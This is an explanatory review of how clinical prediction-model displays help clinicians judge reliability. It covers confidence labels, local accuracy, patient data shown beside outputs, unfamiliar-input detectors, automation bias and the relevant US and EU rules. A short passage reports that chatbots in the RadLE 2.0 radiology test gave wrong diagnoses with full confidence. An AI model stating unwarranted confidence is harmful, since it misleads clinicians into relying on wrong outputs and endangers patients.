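# How display design tells clinicians when to trust a clinical algorithm: implicit cues and explicit confidence labels

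## What a clinical model's display shows and what reliance means

A clinical prediction model is software that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate how likely the patient is to have a condition or soon develop one. No such model is equally accurate for everyone, so clinicians have to judge how much weight to give each patient's estimate. They see the estimate on a screen, usually inside the electronic health record, and what the screen shows beside it can make that judgment easier or harder.

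Sepsis is a runaway response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. It can kill within hours, but a blood culture, the standard laboratory test, takes at least eight hours to come back. Suppose a doctor in intensive care opens a patient's record and sees a 50% risk of sepsis in the next four hours, labelled "82% confident". A second design shows the same 50% for the same patient, but replaces the confidence label with a blood pressure of 92/54, lower than an hour ago, a white cell count just above the normal range, and an empty row for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), because nobody has sent the sample yet.

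The phrase "82% confident" is an explicit confidence label, which is a number, category, interval or phrase on the screen that gives the model's confidence in an output. The blood pressure, the cell count and the empty row are implicit cues. An implicit cue is anything else on the screen from which a clinician can infer whether an output deserves trust. A doctor can read a label in a second but cannot check it on the spot. Interpreting the cues takes longer and requires expertise, but the doctor can bring in facts that the model never received, such as that the pressure fell just after a dose of sedative.

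Most real screens combine implicit cues with explicit labels. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SepsisLab, a prototype that shows vital signs, laboratory results and medical history in the middle of the screen. To the right, a line plots the risk score up to the present and four hours ahead, with a grey band around it to show the model's uncertainty. Above it is a list of the missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. The band is an explicit label, and the patient's values and the missing tests are implicit cues. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on screens for health professionals and identifies 15 kinds of information on them, including the patient's input data, normal ranges, the model's confidence and its overall performance.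 It cites SepsisLab as an example both of showing a prediction with its confidence and of showing patient values against normal ranges.

### Risk, confidence, accuracy and reliability

A doctor who sees "82% confident" beside a risk of 50% could fairly ask what the 82% refers to. The predicted risk of 50% means that, among people with the same recorded values, half are expected to develop sepsis. The confidence of 82% is the model's rating of how certain that estimate is. Overall accuracy describes how the model performed across every patient in a test. The doctor needs to know the output's reliability, which is how likely it is to be correct for this patient or this kind of patient, and none of the other three measures gives that directly.

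Risk and confidence are easiest to confuse when a model gives a yes-or-no answer. If a screen reads "sepsis, 82% confident", the 82% is often the predicted risk relabeled, and a risk of 18% would appear as "no sepsis, 82% confident". A risk of 50% would then get the lowest confidence the label can show, which makes the estimate look like a guess.

A predicted risk of 50% can rest on strong or weak evidence. Suppose that 1,000 earlier patients had the same values as this one and 500 of them developed sepsis. The best estimate of this patient's risk is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 53%. The evidence for that estimate is strong, although it doesn't show whether this patient will develop sepsis. If there were only ten earlier patients and five developed sepsis, the estimate would still be 50%, but the interval would run from roughly 24% to 76%, and data from a few more patients could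 easily change the estimate.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, use CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury, to draw the same contrast. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval is a high risk. If the interval had run from 8.1% to 89.1%, they argue, one might doubt that the model could inform a decision about this person at all. They also present a simulation in which the plausible estimates for one person could span from 0 to 100% when the model was developed on 50 patients, and larger samples narrowed the spread. One simulated person had a true risk of exactly 50%, so an estimate closer to 0 or 100% would have looked more decisive but been less accurate.

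A model's overall accuracy can differ from its reliability for a particular group of patients. To judge whether a risk score is right about one patient, a hospital needs a threshold above which an alert fires. The alert is right if the patient goes on to develop sepsis. If a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, including 760 of the 800 with complete laboratory results (95%), it is right for only 140 of the 200 with missing results (70%). A doctor who has heard that the model is "90% accurate" and sees an empty lactate row will overestimate its accuracy for such patients by 20 percentage points.

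Clinicians seem well aware of this. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about hypothetical alerts. Overall accuracy mattered to them when a tool was new, but whether they would keep using it depended on whether its predictions kept matching what happened to their own patients. The group was small, and most already knew something about machine learning.

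A model's confidence labels are calibrated when they match its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs labelled 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, and a calibrated model can still be unhelpful for individual patients. If one patient in ten on a ward develops sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated on that ward but does not help clinicians tell which patients will develop it.

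### Where the uncertainty comes from

Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty arises when a blood pressure cuff gives a noisy reading, a sample never reaches the laboratory, or a patient's presentation is so ambiguous that even complete records would leave the diagnosis open. Model uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. A model trained on data from few transplant patients has little basis for an estimate about a new one, however complete that patient's record.

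The difference matters for a display because the remedies differ. If a lactate result is missing, the doctor can order the test, and SepsisLab's list of missing tests is meant to prompt this. If the training data included too few transplant patients, no blood test will make up for that, and the doctor can only give the estimate less weight. Some of what happens to patients is chance, which neither a test nor a better model can remove.

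Researchers differ in how they classify uncertainty. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) define aleatoric uncertainty as the chance that would remain even with the best possible model. They class everything else, including missing data, as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. That is a reasonable choice for statisticians, but for someone designing a screen, it matters more whether the clinician can do anything about the missing information at the bedside.

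Barreñada and colleagues also measured how large the model's share can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using synthetic data modelled on real patients, and applied every model to the same 100 real patients. When only the random draw of training patients varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When they also varied the statistical method, the handling of measurements and missing values, and the hospital that supplied the data, the span with 10,000 training patients averaged 39 points and reached 99 for one patient.

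Yet these models did well across the whole test group, averaging 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. They could still disagree seriously about individual patients. When surgery was recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models contradicted the majority about a given patient. A confidence label based on the usual statistical interval would not show this disagreement, because the interval reflects only the random draw of training patients. A hospital could therefore print a narrow band around an estimate when another respectable model would have given a very different one.

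### Following the model and overriding it

Reliance is what the clinician does with the model's output. In the simplest case, the model is either right or wrong and the clinician either follows or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. Each example in the table begins with a sepsis alert.

| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient is developing sepsis and the doctor starts treatment | Underreliance: the patient is developing sepsis and the doctor dismisses the alert |
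| **Model wrong** | Overreliance: the patient is not developing sepsis and the doctor gives antibiotics anyway | Appropriate reliance: the patient is not developing sepsis and the doctor dismisses the alert |

Overreliance can also be less obvious, as when a score stays low and a reassured doctor waits while the patient deteriorates. Authors use different terms: *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, for instance, calls overreliance "overtrust" and underreliance "disuse".

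A display that merely persuades clinicians to follow the model more often moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. A display that conveys reliability should make clinicians follow the model more when it is right and override it more when it is wrong, which is much harder to achieve.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as the tendency to defer to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. A doctor who treats a patient because of a red score, despite normal blood pressure and a normal lactate on the same screen, may be showing this bias. One case of overreliance does not prove it, since a careful doctor can weigh all the evidence and still agree with a model that turns out to be wrong. But automation bias can clearly make implicit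 cues ineffective, because they only help clinicians who are still looking at them.

Other clinicians ignore a model altogether. Before designing SepsisLab, Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital used the sepsis module sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health records. All six ignored its score. Whether that was underreliance depends on how often the score was right, and they disagreed about that. One thought it was inaccurate most of the time, while another thought it was mostly correct but no use in deciding what to do next. By contrast, dermatologists in a 2025 online experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, though they usually kept their own answer even when it was wrong and the model's was right.

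The four cells do not show whether a clinician who agreed with the model relied on it. An emergency physician told Zhang and colleagues that the sepsis alert often fired two or three hours after she had begun treatment, so she agreed with the model without relying on it. Experimenters therefore often record an answer both before and after the output appears, as the measures of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) require.

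The table has no cell for partial reliance. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians may take up one part of a recommendation and leave the rest, and that even a mistaken diagnosis can prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up. One clinician interviewed by Zhang and colleagues doubted that either a 10% or a 90% score would change the decision, but would gladly take a reminder to consider sepsis. The table can still be useful, and Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon measures of reliance, but it fits a yes-or-no diagnosis much better than a morning's care of a complicated patient.

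### Why trust is not the same as reliance

Asking clinicians whether they trust a model is not enough to find out whether they rely on it. John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 review of trust in automation underlies much of this work, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which trust makes more likely but does not determine.

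Benda, Novak and colleagues adapted this model for medicine in *Trust in AI* (2021). In their account, a clinician's trust should depend on the tool's purpose, the process by which it reaches a recommendation, and its performance in the setting where it is used. For the sepsis score, the doctor would want to know whether its makers meant it for early warning or for confirming a diagnosis, which measurements go into it, and how often it is right about patients like this one. A label such as "82% confident" is only about performance. The measurements beside the score also reveal something about the process, if the screen makes clear which ones the model used.

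Factors other than trust can affect whether clinicians rely on a model. A doctor may trust an alert but not need it because treatment has already begun. Hospital policy can also require nurses to acknowledge alerts whether or not they trust them, as it did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians worked out how the model operated and weighed the risks before deciding whether to rely on it, and their duty of care limited how much they would.

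*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that, of 57 acute-care clinicians surveyed, 75% said they would trust AI somewhat or strongly for stable ward patients and 44% said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. The large drop is plausible, but these answers don't measure how often clinicians follow an algorithm's advice. A clinician in the 44% might still override most sepsis alerts, and a sceptic might follow nearly all of them on a busy night, when there is no time to check each one.

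## Deciding what the display has to say about reliability

A designer can choose from four kinds of reliability information to help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. The table uses invented figures to show how each might appear beside the sepsis estimate.

| Information | Example on the sepsis screen | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Correct for 90% of patients" | A set of test patients with known outcomes |
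| The model's confidence in this case | "82% confident" | A score for each output, and a check of its calibration |
| Local accuracy: the share of past cases resembling this one in which the model was correct | "Correct for 70% of patients with missing laboratory results" | Many past cases with known outcomes, and a rule for which ones count as similar |
| A warning that the input is unlike the training data | "The training data included few patients like this one" | A record of the training data, and a way to measure how far a new patient is from it |

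Overall accuracy is the easiest of these to provide, because developers already measure it. It can help a hospital decide whether to buy a model, but it is the same for every patient, so showing it doesn't help a doctor decide which outputs to override.

### What a "98% accurate" label hides

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a neural network that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into four classes. The classes are normal beats, ventricular ectopic beats (which start in the heart's lower chambers), supraventricular ectopic beats (which start above those chambers), and fusion beats (in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge). The network correctly classified 98.3% of 20,284 test beats. The last column below is calculated from the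 other two.

| Class | Share of beats | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 beats of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% | 36 |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% | 31 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% | 80 |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% | 24 |

The overall figure is the average of the four accuracies, weighted by how common each class is:

0.893 × 99.6 + 0.071 × 95.7 + 0.027 × 70.5 + 0.008 × 70.4 = 98.2

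The rounded shares add up to 99.9%, and dividing the 98.2% total by 0.999 gives the published 98.3%. Normal beats contribute 88.9 of the 98.2 percentage points. The supraventricular and fusion beats account for about 61% of the errors, but they hardly affect the total because they make up only 3.5% of the data. A program that called every beat normal would be right 89% of the time and would miss every abnormal beat.

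A cardiologist who reads "98% accurate" will expect about two errors in 100 beats, but for supraventricular beats the number is nearly 30. The developers did not add examples of the rare classes to correct the imbalance, because they wanted to see whether a display could reveal it. Another network might therefore do better on the rare beats, but overall accuracy will understate the error rate on difficult cases for any model where those cases are uncommon.

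Overall accuracy also depends on the patients. Suppose a heart clinic records 60% normal beats, 20% ventricular, 15% supraventricular and 5% fusion. If the network's accuracy on each class is unchanged, its overall accuracy there is 93%, and a label that still says 98% is wrong.

Class accuracies alone wouldn't tell the cardiologist how often an answer is right, because the screen shows the class the network chose, not the beat's true class. Of 10,000 beats, the network correctly calls about 8,894 normal. Even if it also called all 134 misclassified abnormal beats normal, its "normal" answers would be right 98.5% of the time. Its "supraventricular" answers could be right anywhere from 68% to 100% of the time, depending on how many other beats it mistakes for supraventricular ones. To put a useful figure beside an answer, the designer has to count how often that answer was correct.

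### Confidence in one case and accuracy in similar cases

A confidence score, unlike overall accuracy, varies from patient to patient, and most models already produce one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Predictions* that a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple models, can get its score by averaging their probabilities. A neural network usually converts the raw scores in its last layer into probabilities that add up to 1.

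These numbers may not be calibrated. According to *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), deep-learning models in particular are often badly calibrated. A developer therefore has to compare the scores with outcomes in patients who were not in the training data, and adjust the scores if they don't match the outcomes.

Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a test in which 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases and rated their own confidence from 0 to 4. A confident error lost as many points as a confident correct answer earned, and "I don't know" lost none. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, and several would have scored much better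 by declining to answer more often. A chatbot's written confidence rating differs from a probability from a classifier's last layer, but a designer should test either before showing it to clinicians.

Local accuracy avoids some of this difficulty because it is a count of what happened. For the sepsis patient, the screen can show that the model was right for 70% of the 200 patients with missing laboratory results. The weakness of local accuracy is that someone has to decide which patients count as similar. A broad group may not fit the patient, but narrowing it makes the figure less certain. With all 200 patients, the 95% interval around the 70% runs from about 63% to 76%. If this patient has also had a transplant, and the group includes only ten transplant patients, of whom the model was right for seven, the figure is still 70% but the interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%.

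### Testing the choices on an income task

Behzad and colleagues compared overall accuracy, confidence and local accuracy in one experiment. They recruited 272 US adults online, about 50 for each of five conditions. Participants saw a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 scored ones, learned after each answer whether it was correct, and could earn a bonus for good results.

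One group worked without a model. The other four saw answers from a random forest that was right 80% of the time. One of these four groups saw only the answers. The other three also saw either the 80% figure, the model's confidence, or both the 80% figure and the model's accuracy for similar people.

To calculate local accuracy, the researchers trained a decision tree on the random forest's mistakes. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions about their features, and people sorted into the same final group counted as similar. The screen showed how often the random forest had been right for that group, for example 82.5%. The tree predicted poorly whether the forest would be right, with 66% accuracy compared with 50% for a coin toss. The mistakes it learned from also came from the forest's own training data, where the forest was 90% accurate. A hospital would do better to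 collect mistakes from cases the model hasn't seen before, because those are the kind clinicians will encounter.

The model was wrong in 8 of the 40 scored cases. The researchers chose the cases so that confidence and local accuracy were below 80% in four of these errors, which gave participants a reason to doubt the answer. In the other four, both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading.

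The table shows the average scores. For the groups with a model, it also shows the odds that participants followed the model, relative to the group that saw only the model's answer. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high as in that group. The odds are adjusted for age and practice scores.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following: model right | Model wrong, low figure | Model wrong, high figure |
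|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Answer and local accuracy | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The 80% label made people somewhat more willing to follow the model, by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong (the increases for wrong answers were not statistically significant). It therefore did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence and local accuracy figures did help when they were informative. When the figures were misleading, people who saw either one followed wrong answers more often than people who saw no figure.

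The gains were small. Participants who saw confidence scores got about 33 of 40 cases right, compared with 31 for people working alone and 32 for the model. Only the groups shown confidence or local accuracy scored significantly higher than the people without a model, and the researchers had recruited that comparison group in a separate batch. Participants shown confidence scored 3.5 percentage points higher than those who saw only the model's answer, and those shown local accuracy scored 2.5 points higher, but the paper does not report a test of either difference.

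### How far the advice for physicians holds

A year later, four of the same researchers and a colleague at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center used a 272-person study that matches this one to give advice on clinical software. In the abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) write that stating overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", while information about similar past cases did. According to the 2025 paper's introduction, however, any level of information about the model's performance improved results.

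The 2026 account is closer to the data. People who saw the 80% label scored 1.6 points higher than those without a model, but the difference was not significant. "Not at all" is still too strong for a study of this size, because the published standard error is consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about five.

When the model was wrong but confident, people in the 2025 results who saw local accuracy had almost twice the odds of following its answer as people who saw only the answer. They followed it less than people who saw confidence scores did, but that difference was not significant. These results only weakly support Gurney and colleagues' claim in the abstract that local accuracy was especially valuable in such cases. They also leave out of the abstract that confidence scores improved decisions at least as much as local accuracy did.

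Some of this should apply to medicine. A label that never changes can't show doctors which answers to doubt, whatever their training. Clinicians, like the participants, will probably also sometimes make errors because they trust a reassuring figure.

The size of the benefit may be different for clinicians. A physician knows much more about sepsis than most people know about strangers' incomes, and can examine the patient. Participants also saw the right answer within seconds, 50 times in a row, so they could learn how far to trust the figures. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust a model through exposure rather than explanation, but a doctor may not find out whether an alert was right until days later, if at all.

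The experiment also cannot settle whether a clinical display should show confidence or local accuracy, because Behzad and colleagues selected cases in which both figures were on the same side of 80%. Designers most need advice about cases where the figures conflict, such as a patient for whom the model is 95% confident although it has been right for only 60% of similar patients.

### Warning that an input is unfamiliar

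Confidence and local accuracy both depend on data from comparable patients. A model trained on no such patients will usually still produce an answer, often a confident one. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, fed unfamiliar data to published models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. The skin model classed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on skin images from a different collection, and the lung model's fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope.

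One detector they tried uses Mahalanobis distance. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at every layer. For each diagnosis, the detector stores the average list in the training data and how widely the lists spread around it. It then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average, allowing for that spread. A second detector uses Gram matrices, which record how features inside the network vary together, and looks for combinations outside the range found in training. Neither detector requires retraining the model.

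Park and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs passed, so one familiar input in 20 set off a false alarm. At that setting, the Mahalanobis detector flagged all the photographs of faces. It flagged only 10% of the skin images from the other collection, and the Gram detector flagged 26%, even though the model's accuracy was 18 points lower on these images. For the Parkinson's model, both detectors flagged at least 98% of a comparable set. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that rejects absurd inputs will also flag images from a new camera or a different group of patients.

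The researchers then turned the detector's output into a score from 0 to 100. They tested it online with 192 lay people because they had consumer health apps in mind. Each participant saw 24 simulated results, half of them with the score, and was told that the model was 90% accurate. High scores raised participants' trust in a result and low scores reduced it. The effect on trust was moderate (0.39, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large), and the effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller (0.18).

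These statements are about imaginary decisions, and the experiment did not measure whether the score helped anyone follow correct results and reject wrong ones. High scores also appeared alongside inputs that looked sensible, so some participants may have been judging the picture as well as the score.

Park and colleagues call the number a "confidence score", which could also mislead clinicians. It measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and the researchers scaled it so that most familiar inputs scored 90 or more. The model was right about only 78.5% of familiar lung recordings, even though most of them would score that high. A doctor will probably read "confidence 95" as a 95% chance that the answer is right, so a designer who uses a detector like this should label its score as a measure of familiarity.

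### Telling clinicians before they decide

A warning can also come after clinicians have made up their minds. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to 32 physicians, 29 of whom were still in training. For each case, the physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue, at least three times. They made the first choice after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red, and the second after seeing a simulated model's predictions for the patient. Before the third, they read whether the model's training data had included similar patients and how the model had performed in outside tests.

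In one case the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. In another it also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 (88%) switched. They switched before reading anything about the model's quality.

Hussain and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with automation bias, but it is less clear that it was overreliance. The invented cases had no correct answer, and the training data did include patients similar to these two, so a prediction for the individual might reasonably have outweighed a trial average. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant.

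A third case is more worrying, because the training data included no similar patients. After seeing the prediction, 23 physicians switched to blue. When they learned about the gap in the training data, their average confidence in their choice fell, but only three changed treatment. The warning had a larger effect in another such case, where nine of the 32 changed treatment.

Interviews with six of the physicians suggest one reason the warning had so little effect in the third case. Two discounted it because the model had performed well in outside tests, and the screen showed those results at the same time as the warning. Good overall accuracy can thus lead doctors to discount a warning about a particular patient, even though the warning is more specific. A designer could put the warning beside the prediction and leave the test results on another page.

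Hussain and colleagues suggest making clinicians review the model's quality before they see its predictions. That is sensible, but their experiment always showed the predictions first, so it doesn't show whether the change would work. Clinicians may also not understand the information about quality. In three of the cases, the physicians also read whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a separate group of patients. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe that check.

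### What the rules require

In the United States, the law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January 2026 and still listed as final that September. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions rather than direct them. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any criterion remains subject to FDA oversight as a device.

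No display could exempt the heartbeat classifier, because the FDA treats detecting abnormal rhythms from an ECG as a device function. The sepsis score would probably be a device too, because it looks only four hours ahead and the guidance lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA now doubts whether clinicians can independently review software meant for time-critical decisions. The agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

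According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers of software that can qualify should meet the criterion on independent review by describing the intended users, the inputs and their quality, the methods, the validation and the limitations in plain language, and by showing the output in the context of the patient. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, adds that clinicians should get relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. The empty lactate row on the sepsis screen would show one such unknown. Neither summary mentions a confidence score or local accuracy.

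A separate set of US rules covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. Since January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services has required makers of certified records to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, training data and measured performance. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement, so developers need to check whether it still applies to a new product.

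The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that can reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Neither article yet applies to these devices, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Even then, a developer could meet much of Article 13 by putting the information in a manual, which a doctor is unlikely to consult during a night shift.

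## Placing the model's output beside the patient's own data

A doctor with a patient's chart open already has much of the information needed to judge a model's output. If the output appears next to the raw patient data (the measurements, images, signals and notes themselves, before the model has processed them), the doctor can check whether it fits this patient. The check has four steps:

1. Read the data and form a view of the patient.
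2. Compare that view with the model's output.
3. If the two disagree, look for the cause.
4. Give the output less weight or revise the view, depending on the cause.

Suppose that a patient's sepsis score jumps to 50%, but the doctor thinks the patient is recovering. The table gives four possible causes.

| Cause of the mismatch | What the doctor finds | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| A detached sensor | Oxygen saturation fell from 97% to 60% in seconds, but the patient is breathing normally | Reattaches the sensor and ignores the score until it updates |
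| A missing laboratory value | The lactate row is empty | Orders the test and treats the score as provisional |
| A fact the model never received | A nurse's note records a sedative just before the blood pressure fell | Gives the score less weight |
| A sign the doctor overlooked | The white cell count has doubled since yesterday | Revises the view and takes the score more seriously |

A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate. A doctor who blames the model every time will dismiss some alerts that were right.

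A mismatch between the model's output and the patient's data is stronger evidence of an error when mismatches are much more common with wrong outputs than with right ones. Suppose that 140 of 200 sepsis alerts are right and 60 are wrong. A doctor who never looked at the data could only assume that each alert had a 70% chance of being right. If the data visibly conflict with 14 of the right alerts and 30 of the wrong ones, then an alert that conflicts with the data is right in 14 of 44 cases (32%), and one that doesn't is right in 126 of 156 (81%).

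A doctor who notices only half of the conflicts gets much less from the check. The alerts that seem fine then include seven more right ones and 15 more wrong ones, so 133 of 178 (75%) are right. This is barely better than the 70% the doctor could have assumed without checking.

Agreement between the data and the score can also mislead, because the model calculated the score from the same data. If a badly fitted cuff gives a falsely low blood pressure, the score rises, and the low pressure on the screen seems to confirm it. Measuring the pressure again by hand is a better check, because the model has not used that reading.

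### What the check requires

Like any implicit cue, the patient's data take time and expertise to interpret, and clinicians often read quickly. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 US clinicians, half of them still in training, used a chatbot to work through two complex cases involving transplant patients. In 70% of encounters, they scanned its answer for a drug name, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable, and did not read the rest. They were skimming the chatbot's answer rather than a patient's chart, but doctors on a busy ward have even less time to read either.

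Finally, the visible data must be able to confirm or refute the output. If a model reports that a patient's blood pressure is falling, clinicians can verify this on the chart. If it predicts that a patient will die within a year, today's results can make the prediction look implausible but can't refute it. Treatment advice can be even harder to check, because experts may disagree about the right treatment even when they have all the data. It is difficult for such outputs to meet the FDA's criterion that professionals must be able to review a recommendation independently, however much data the screen shows.

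### Sepsis treatment advice beside patient trends

Two studies of sepsis treatment show how intensive care clinicians use a display of this kind. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the choice between them is often uncertain.

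*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a model called the AI Clinician with 24 clinicians from one US hospital system. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it recommends the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, out of 25, that it estimates will reduce deaths the most. The screen showed line charts of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, with abnormal values in red, beside a panel for the model's advice.

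Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from a research database. For the first patient, the panel was empty. For the second, it showed only the advice, and for the third, it also showed a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the model's grouping of the patient. For the fourth, it compared five possible treatments by the model's score and by how often clinicians had chosen them for similar patients. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

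| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up parts of the advice, such as the drug but not its dose or timing |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or overrode it, depending on how certain they were |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Some clinicians checked the advice against the data. One was going to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, but looked at the record again, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to give some fluid as well. Another rejected advice to give a vasopressor and a little fluid, because the patient's high blood sugar suggested that she was losing a lot of water in her urine.

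Overall, the advice had little effect on what clinicians chose. Their decisions fully matched the model's advice about 42% of the time when they could see it and 33% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanatory charts did not increase agreement, although clinicians rated the advice as more useful with the chart of influential measurements than without any chart.

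We can't tell from these figures whether the clinicians relied on the model appropriately, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. One clinician lost confidence in the model when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. But Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help, so the advice may have been reasonable. They also chose cases in which the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done, which probably made the clinicians in the study less likely to agree with it.

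More worryingly for this kind of display, the clinicians tended to trust or doubt the advice throughout, rarely adjusting for the type of patient even with each patient's data in front of them. However, the study gave them little chance to do better, because the screen showed roughly the same information that the model had used. They could interpret the data differently, but they had few facts that the model lacked.

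Eleven of the 24 said they would want to collect such facts at the bedside. They could raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid would help, or examine the patient with ultrasound. One said they would go into the patient's room and do both if they disagreed with the model about fluids, so a disagreement can prompt a useful test even when nothing on the screen can resolve it.

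### Which information changed clinicians' reasoning

In a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined separate pieces of AI information rather than a single recommendation. They first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases, three with AI information and one without. The screen showed 56 measurements and treatments with their histories, a written description of the case, and a box for the AI information.

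A model found the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. The researchers used these patients to produce eight kinds of information, which they combined into seven displays. The table summarises how each kind of information influenced the physicians' reasoning.

| AI information | Influence on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | None observed |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Physicians looked more closely at conflicting signs |
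| Risk score | High or low scores supported an existing plan, and middling scores encouraged physicians to gather information |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Physicians used it to choose between plausible plans |
| How often clinicians chose a treatment for similar patients | A common choice reassured physicians, and a rare one made them reconsider |
| Whether most clinicians chose the same treatment | Agreement swayed choices, and disagreement suggested that several plans were acceptable |
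| Mention of a treatment | Physicians considered it |
| Recommended treatment | Physicians accepted it, adapted it or gave reasons for rejecting it |

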